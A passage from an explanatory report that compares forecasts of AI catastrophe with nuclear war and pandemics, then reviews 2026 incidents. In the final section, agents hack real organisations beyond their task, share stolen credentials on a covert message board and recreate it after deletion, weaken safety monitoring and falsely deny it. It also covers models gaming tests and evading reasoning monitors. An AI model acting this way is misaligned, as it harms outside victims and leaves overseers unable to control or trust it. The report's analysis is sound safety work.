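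In November he was more specific, putting the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he also gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, there could be a superintelligence within a year powerful enough to overthrow the government. If a takeover would require such a system, and both figures cover the same year, they imply about a 30% chance that it would take over once it existed.

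Klainerman mentions two higher estimates, one from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and one from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. The table lists them alongside Hubinger's and Christiano's.

| Researcher | Outcome | Probability | Period and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | Next ten years |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | About 10% | Next year |
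| Geoffrey Irving | Human extinction | About 50% | No period given |
| Marcus Williams | Human extinction | 70% (reportedly) | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

Hubinger and Christiano both gave a number near 10%, but Hubinger's covers ten years and Christiano's covers one. At a constant rate, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, so Christiano's yearly figure is roughly ten times higher. However, his estimate is for a takeover, which could leave people alive. Williams's estimate comes to about 33% a year, but only if governments and companies do nothing to slow down. He could also believe that they will probably act and that the overall risk is much lower.

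Hubinger's 1% a year equals Martin Hellman's estimate for nuclear war. If both were correct, AI would be the greater danger, because a nuclear war would probably leave billions of survivors. However, Hellman could base his estimate on recorded near misses between armed states, while Hubinger had incidents with existing AI systems but no case in which one had come close to killing everyone.

### Is p(doom) a statistic?

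Critics object that figures like these rest on no data. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that a probability must be based on either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory of how the event happens. They argued that estimates for extinction by AI lack both kinds of support, which estimates for asteroid impacts have. They therefore consider a researcher's p(doom) an intuition expressed as a number, and think governments should not base policy on it.

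They are right about where the numbers come from. Freitas-Groff and Carlsmith both got very different answers when they changed their assumptions. Knowing how to train a language model helps a researcher predict what the next one may be able to do, but it is little help in predicting how governments would respond to an emergency. People also use "p(doom)" to mean different things. One person may mean the chance of extinction by 2030, and another the chance of a permanent loss of control at any time.

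Experience will not quickly show which experts are right either. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance of an AI takeover in the coming year, another gives 0.1%, and an observer considers them equally credible. If the year passes without a takeover, the observer should still give the first expert a 47% chance of being right, down from 50%. Weather forecasters can check thousands of past forecasts to see whether it rained on about 10% of the days when they gave a 10% chance. Nobody can build such a record for extinction, so forecasting tournaments test people on shorter-run questions first.

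The September statements are not independent evidence, because the researchers made them within days of each other, some in direct response to Coxon's resignation, and had access to many of the same arguments and incidents. A researcher who thought the risk was one in a million would have had little reason to post about it, and newspapers would have had little reason to report such a post.

The numbers are still useful. "Meaningful risk" could mean 1% or 40%, whereas a stated probability with a date lets other people see what someone believes and whether it fits their other claims. A company that releases a powerful model has already judged the risk acceptable, whether or not it gives a number. The difference between 10% and 15% means very little, but when someone who knows the systems well says "more than 10%", it seems most sensible to read that as a sincere statement that the danger is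 too likely to ignore.

### What 241 language models answered

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 AI language models from 33 developers Grace's general question word for word, five times at each available setting. Human answers had varied widely, but the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, with a median of 10.0%. When asked for the most likely cause, the models gave loss of control in 88% of answers and almost never gave malicious use, the most common worry in the UCL survey.

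Kauk thinks the 241 models' answers more likely reflect views in their training data than independent expert judgement. People wrote that data, which may well have included the question itself and the published results, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to experts, polls or forecasts. Developers' alignment training may also have pushed the answers closer together. Because the models were trained on much the same material, their answers are not independent, so asking more models adds little. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates, which also fits this explanation, though it did make them less certain.

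More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, and this pattern is harder to explain as simple repetition. Kauk considers whether better models have some real knowledge of their own abilities, but the data do not show this, and more capable models might just reproduce the published debate more faithfully. Researchers could investigate this by training models without any published estimates of the risk and checking whether they still answered about 10%.

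## Forecasts that put AI and other threats on one scale

The surveys of AI researchers asked only about AI, so they cannot show whether those researchers worry more about nuclear war. A few forecasting studies have asked the same people about several threats, using one definition of disaster for all of them. These studies come closest to testing whether the risks are comparable, and the answer depends heavily on how many deaths the definition requires.

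### Ord's estimates

The best-known figures come from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which gives his personal estimates of the chance that each of several threats would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

| Threat | Chance in the next century |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human aims | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
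| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes, including others he lists | 1 in 6 |

On these figures AI is a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war. Ord says the figures should be about the right order of magnitude, but any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. Engineered pandemics could therefore be more dangerous than AI, but nuclear war would still be far less dangerous than AI even at three times his estimate. The figures also allow for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the dangers, so they are not estimates of the risk if nobody acted.

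These figures cover only existential catastrophe, so a nuclear war that killed half the world would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt civilisation. Someone could therefore accept Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 and still think a nuclear war quite likely.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, tried to replace individual guesses with a more systematic method. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan, which was to bring subject experts together with skilled forecasters, offer them money for good answers, and let their views converge.

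The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of experts and superforecasters. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups debated again and submitted new forecasts.

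Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy, but participants could not wait until 2100 for a prize, and nobody would be alive to receive one for correctly forecasting extinction. For questions about the years after 2030, the organisers instead used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and scored higher for closer predictions. They also gave prizes for good written explanations. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, cites evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also tend to make accurate short-run forecasts. Nobody knows whether this holds for forecasts decades ahead.

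The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means more than 10% of people die within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 remain. The experts in each row specialise in that threat, except in the last row, which covers all the experts.

| Threat | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
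| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. The experts ranked AI first for both. They also thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, though both of their extinction estimates were seven or eight times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters' estimates for the two threats are easier to compare because the same 88 people made both, whereas different specialists produced each of the experts' estimates and may have been especially worried about their own subject.

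The order changes because the superforecasters' figures imply that an AI catastrophe is more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction. Dividing their extinction figures by their catastrophe figures gives roughly one in six for AI catastrophes and one in 54 for nuclear ones. These ratios are only approximate because they combine medians from different questions. But they fit RAND's view that billions would survive a nuclear war, and the argument that an AI with its own goals might act against survivors who got in its way.

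The figures for pathogens deserve less weight. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, explains that the organisers feared discussion might produce dangerous ideas, so they asked about catastrophes caused by pathogens in separate surveys, without debate. Only seven specialists in biological risk answered the final survey.

Even where there was a historical record, participants relied heavily on their own judgement. Several teams used past epidemics to calculate a 20 to 24% chance that, by 2100, a natural disease would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. The median forecasts were lower, at 3.63% for superforecasters and 8.14% for specialists, mainly because participants expected modern medicine to help. For nuclear war, the Forecasting Research Institute found that most participants started from a base rate of zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki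 fell far short of a global catastrophe. Others counted the bombings as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team noted that this choice could change the answer by a factor of ten or more. Participants also disagreed about how bad a nuclear winter would be.

The organisers also asked about priorities, the subject of the 2023 statement. Both groups gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that did not yet spend anything on these dangers, the superforecasters ended up giving nuclear weapons the largest share. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded, given what others were already spending. If so, a person can think nuclear war is the more likely catastrophe and still want additional money to go to AI.

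### Why months of argument changed so little

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Practical problems may partly explain this. Participants commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* recalled waiting more than a week for replies, reading hastily written notes and working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

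The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller study with much more contact between participants, reported in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, read, wrote and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause either human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

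The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussions did not cause all of this small change, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields, and the worried group gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics also thought killing everyone would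 remain difficult, and were more confident that society would respond in time.

The two groups nearly agreed about the risk over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery. "Sceptic" is therefore a slightly misleading label, since many of them were sceptical only about this century. Some sceptics also considered a 1% risk high, and one thought a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

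The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would report that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, averaged over the possible answers. The sceptics said such a demonstration would move them more than any theoretical argument, and the worried group said they would be reassured if years passed without one.

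The two groups disagreed because they started from different places. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Freitas-Groff could not settle this choice between reference classes with data, and the 22 people could not settle it through discussion, even with plenty of time.

### How the tournament's short-run forecasts turned out

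Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that could be checked against events by the time it was published. The superforecasters and the experts had both underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%, to the actual results on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and to the actual date of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

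Over all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate, partly because the experts had been even more overoptimistic about green technology. Neither group's typical member did better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The institute also found no significant link between a person's accuracy on these questions and how large they thought the long-term risks were, so the results don't show that the experts are right about extinction.

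A survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much the superforecasters' slow timelines affected their estimates. The superforecasters who answered it gave a median probability of 0.225% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. When the organisers told them to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, their median rose to 1%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6% under the same assumption. So if the superforecasters were wrong only about timing, their corrected estimate would still be half the experts' original figure.

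People who were good at predicting other participants' answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of the AI experts by this measure had a median of 0.24% for extinction by AI, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. That could be a sign of better judgement, but the top fifth consisted of only five people. The superforecasters' advantage in this exercise came from predicting one another, and Hadshar points out that they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

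Later forecasts have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The experts and superforecasters expected AI to take until 2030 to reach capabilities of this kind, but OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists within months of the survey. Taken literally, the experts' figures then implied a fivefold increase in risk. Hong's trial is a reason for caution, since the models of mid-2025 did little to help novices in a real laboratory.

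### The 2026 panel

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, is the most recent attempt to compare AI with all other causes of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results.

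The institute kept the tournament's definition of catastrophe but asked for forecasts under different assumptions about how fast AI progresses. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's probability of a catastrophe directly caused by AI.

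| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress was more dangerous because it left society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill at least 10% of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

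The institute also worked out what share of the total risk each expert attributed to AI. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. The 67% looks as if it came from dividing 10 by 15, but it is the median of the individual shares, and the two calculations can give different answers. Suppose there were only three experts:

| Expert | Catastrophe from AI | Catastrophe from any cause | AI's share |
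|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 15% | 27% |
| B | 10% | 12% | 83% |
| C | 18% | 20% | 90% |
| Median | 10% | 15% | 83% |

The medians in the first two columns match the panel's, but the median share is 83%. Expert B gave the median estimate for AI and expert A gave the median for the total, so dividing one by the other produces a share that neither of them holds. For the same reason, subtracting 10 from 15 does not show that the median expert saw a 5% risk from everything other than AI.

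If progress is rapid, the median expert attributes two-thirds of the risk to AI, and so must consider it more dangerous than nuclear war or pandemics, which fall within the remaining third. At 30% the order is unclear, because the other 70% could be mostly nuclear war or spread evenly across several threats. The shares also depend on how people classify disasters with more than one cause. Experts who gave AI a large share said it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it, while those who gave it a small share treated the other threats as largely separate.

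The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance of the same outcome by 2100, without assuming rapid progress. Four years of major advances are unlikely to have made experts less worried, so the difference probably has more to do with who took part.

The rest of the survey covered smaller harms and government action. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of coming by 2035, most probably through errors in critical infrastructure or through cyberattacks. So superforecasters think AI will probably cause harm on this scale, but they doubt that it will kill hundreds of millions of people.

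Experts also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released both models. If AI progress was rapid, experts saw a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Reported US cybercrime losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and experts expected them to reach $70 billion in 2031 if progress was rapid and $46 billion if it was slow.

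### Where war and pandemics rank above AI

The threats rank differently for smaller disasters over a shorter period. In 2024, seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that each of a long list of threats would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. Not everyone answered every question. Some of their results follow.

| Threat | Probability | Range |
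|---|---|---|
| War | 23% | 18 to 40% |
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10 to 30% |
| Something not on the list | 21% | 15 to 30% |
| AI | 10% | 1 to 40% |
| Climate change | 2.5% | 1 to 5% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2 to 2.5% |
| Volcanoes | 1% | 0.2 to 2% |
| Asteroid impact | 0.02% | not given |

War and natural pandemics come first largely because they have killed on this scale before. Samotsvety counted four such pandemics in the past century, which would imply a 33.5% chance in ten years, and then lowered the figure because medicine has improved. It had no such record for AI. Most of the disasters it had in mind would kill far less than a tenth of humanity, which is the tournament's threshold.

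The six forecasters who gave a number for AI also disagreed widely, answering 1, 2, 10, 16, 35 and 40%. The group combined these with a geometric average of the odds, which came to 9.7%, whereas an ordinary average would be 17.3%. On that average, war and natural pandemics would still be ahead of AI, but by much less. The categories overlap too. If an AI designed a biological weapon that someone used in a third world war, the deaths would count under all three headings.

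These estimates are consistent with Ord's, because war could be the most likely cause of a million deaths in the next decade while AI is the most likely cause of extinction in the next century.

### How much weight the forecasts can bear

Superforecasters earned the name on questions that typically resolved within two years, and nobody has a comparable record for forecasts about 2100. Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk from AI at 10 to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone giving such a figure is "really just making a wild guess" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). In the same article, Yann LeCun says that any estimate is a wild guess, but that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

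The panels are not random samples either. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement has long promoted work on existential risk, and the organisers recruited experts partly through organisations in that field. People who volunteer for months of debate about the end of the world may also be unusually open to strange ideas. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that questioning the same panel repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise, but doing so does not make the original panel representative.

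The wording of a forecasting question can change what the answers mean. In an early survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its members what percentage of the panel would choose each progress scenario as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. A forecaster who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected a fifth of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, would have answered 20% for that scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities and corrected this after readers objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

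The answer format matters most when probabilities are very small. When the institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of extinction in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. The same shift would turn 1% into 1 in 100 million. A reader commenting on the announcement suspected that examples of very rare events had lowered the answers more than the odds format itself. One of the institute's employees replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible, since they had firmer opinions or more practice with probabilities, but the tournament had not tested this. Even an eightfold inflation from using percentages, if it affected only the experts' answers, would account for the whole gap between experts and superforecasters on extinction by AI. Each group's ranking of the threats is likely to be more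 reliable than its estimates, because a format that inflates every answer by a similar factor leaves the ranking unchanged.

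## What AI systems have been seen to do

In 2026 AI systems broke into outside organisations' computers several times, so researchers can now check parts of the theoretical argument against real behaviour. None of these systems came close to taking control from humanity, and how much their behaviour reveals about more capable systems is disputed.

The broadest review of the evidence is the second *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February with guidance from more than 100 experts. They treat it as established that models distinguish tests from real use, and exploit loopholes in tests, more often than they did a year earlier. Developers could therefore miss a dangerous ability before release. They list loss of control among AI's possible malfunctions and separate risks that already cause documented harm from those that are more uncertain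 but could be severe. Loss of control is one of the uncertain risks, since nobody has yet permanently lost control of an AI system. They think progress could slow down by 2030, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI starts to speed up AI research.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Some of their evidence was soon out of date. In February they reported that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed later in the year, its models had worked for between 10 and 34 hours at a time.

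### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with exercises where a model must find secret information on a fictional organisation's machine. In four of these exercises, the model had no internet access according to the instructions, but a configuration error had left it connected. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) identifies the contractor as Irregular and reports that the firm made a similar mistake in a test for Meta, whose model also broke into a real company.

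Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

| Model | What it did | What Anthropic concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Acted recklessly and disregarded strong evidence that the systems were real |
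| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Knew that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated outside accounts | Misread the evidence, then stopped on realising that the systems were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Probably no more severe than the other three, on a preliminary look |

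The victims suffered intrusions and, in one case, deleted records. That is serious for them but tiny beside a global catastrophe.

Anthropic's view of the models' intentions changed within weeks. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) first described the three cases and treated them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that the company told Congress much the same in a letter and later retreated from it. By September, Anthropic thought it had been wrong to make strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote.

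Anthropic had changed its mind partly because of experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from a point in the original transcript, changed the evidence it saw, and checked whether it acted differently. When the evidence that the systems were real was clearer, the model admitted more often that it might do harm, but it kept attacking about as readily as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding task were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue and had pursued its task with too little regard for harm. The company calls these failings "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide what had happened.

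These incidents don't fit the idea of a "treacherous turn", because Mythos 5 behaved badly while saying that it was in a test. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, its newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They did so in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. This pattern is reassuring if a model can reliably tell when it is in a test, but Mythos 5 shows that a model can be wrong about this or reason its way to the convenient answer.

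Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads models' written reasoning would have missed the worst incident, because Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Other monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught this behaviour reliably. Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and the company could not find a single root cause in the training.

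Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 attempts by AI models to compromise real people and organisations during its tests in July. Mythos 5 made 17 of the attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made two. The institute's researchers traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours, so they are not independent failures.

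### OpenAI's published cases

In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, OpenAI's staff learned of this only when Hugging Face announced that unknown AI models had hacked it. OpenAI then began a wider review, and by 16 October it had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports under OpenAI's new disclosure policy, including one about an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient". *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) covers cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of those four as critical but took months to discover them.

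In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent could read non-public files and write files to an internal server (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*). OpenAI said the information the agent reached included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Neither the company nor the government has found evidence that the agent reached patient records, though the government was also investigating whether it had entered three other systems.

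OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised for the intrusion and for how it had responded. It described the intrusion as a new kind of cyber incident, which happened during internal training and evaluation. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies largely blamed their agents' behaviour on small operational mistakes and impossible or overly difficult tasks, which drove the agents to "cheat".

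Some of OpenAI's cases go further than Anthropic's. Over several weeks, OpenAI's agents used an internal software system as a message board, where they shared stolen credentials and divided up work. Scientific American reports that the company deleted the board and rebuilt the system, and that the agents then created another board and resumed collaborating. They may have only needed a way to communicate and used the next one available, without aiming to resist the company. Even so, the company's attempt to stop them failed, at least for a time.

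ABC News reported in October that OpenAI had also described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning too much determination to finish a task, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. It had previously rated it "very low", according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably contain most other kinds of misalignment.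 It conceded that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, and that their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grew.

METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on balance that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples the company had withheld from the public version.

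The review was relatively light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions at its request.

Their reasoning makes the "low" rating less reassuring. A model that is safe because it can't do much harm stops being safe once it can, and developers are working hard to make models more capable. In November METR reviewed a different part of the report, with much more access to Anthropic's data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

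Better reviews would need better methods. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to seize control or undermine it. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made a model safer or only taught it to do well on those tests.

### Are these near misses?

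In these incidents, as in the false missile alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983, a safeguard that people relied on failed, and the outcome was much less bad than it might have been. We cannot infer from either kind of event how likely extinction is.

Companies are still finding old incidents, so the number of near misses with AI is uncertain, as is how likely each was to escalate. Suppose we count OpenAI's 19 cases and Anthropic's four as 23 near misses, each with the same independent chance of escalating into a catastrophe. Since none did, the one-in-ten cut-off used for nuclear war rules out only chances above about 9.5% per incident. At 9%, which the count does not rule out, a catastrophe would be more likely than not within eight incidents. The true chance for these models was surely far lower, but we know that from their limited abilities, and the count adds almost no further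 evidence.

The comparison with 1983 also fails because the possible consequences were so different. The missiles that might have been launched in response to a false alarm already existed, and a few people's decisions could have led to millions of deaths. If nobody had stopped Mythos 5, it might have broken into more companies, but there is no known way it could have gone on to kill everyone. For extinction risk, these incidents are closer to finding a fault in a small prototype than to a near miss, though they still matter if the larger version inherits the fault.

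Researchers can rerun an AI incident to test whether luck or good judgement explains the outcome. Nobody can rerun the night of Petrov's decision in 1983, so it is harder to settle which of the two prevented a war. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it understood that the systems were real. When researchers restarted it from earlier points in the transcript, it kept attacking in most runs, and Anthropic concluded that the original outcome may have been lucky.

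### How sceptics explain the incidents

Many security specialists regard these incidents as failures of containment. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the lessons are familiar from the past three decades. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people have lumped together quite different failures. For example, OpenAI's agents found a way out of their enclosure, whereas Anthropic's contractor had left its enclosure open.

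Anthropic agrees that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. But the open connection doesn't explain how the models used it. An ordinary program with a configuration error does not spend hours looking for another way to reach its target. The incidents required both the engineers' mistake and the models' behaviour, so fixing either would have helped.

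Sceptics also point out that the settings were artificial. Anthropic's models had instructions to hack something, had been told that nothing was real, and ran without the protections in customers' versions. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The artificial settings are probably the best reason not to treat the incidents as typical, but there are also cases from everyday life. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a full fitness class. The assistant exploited a flaw in the booking system to cancel a stranger's place.

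METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, but still includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's documentation of three models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The list relies mostly on what companies choose to publish, so it may miss the worst cases, and it can't show how often agents misbehave.

Some analysts suspected that the AI companies were seeking publicity. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Chirag Mehta joked that Anthropic was boasting of three victims to OpenAI's one. AI companies may well like their products to seem powerful, but Hugging Face and the Australian government had no reason to help them advertise.

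One sceptical explanation is over-persistence, meaning that the agents tried too hard to finish their tasks and were not pursuing goals of their own. This fits almost everything Anthropic found. It is a weaker objection than it seems, because the theoretical case for existential risk does not require malice, and Mythos 5 obtained other people's credentials just to complete an exercise. However, over-persistence within a task is not evidence of the lasting goals that a takeover would probably require.

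### Which parts of the theoretical case the evidence supports

The incidents most strongly support the claim that an AI's behaviour can differ from what its makers want. Nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI wanted their agents to attack outsiders, and both companies now call the behaviour misalignment. OpenAI says, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that it used to treat misalignment largely as a research question, but that this year misalignment began to cause "new types of real-world impact". However, the agents were usually pursuing the task they had been given, and the mismatch was mainly in their methods, which nobody had approved.

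There is also good evidence that people can fail to notice such incidents. OpenAI took about two months to discover the Medicare breach, and Anthropic did not find the incident from January until August. Noticing may become harder. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested its newer model Astra, the model's written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour. The evidence that people would be unable to stop a dangerous system is much weaker. The second message board shows that one attempt to stop a system can fail, but the companies eventually regained control.

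The evidence partly supports the theory's claims about goals and power. As the theory predicts, the agents planned over many hours and acquired access that helped them. But Anthropic found no sign that its models were seeking power for any later purpose, and the false denial at OpenAI is too poorly understood to show a lasting plan to deceive.

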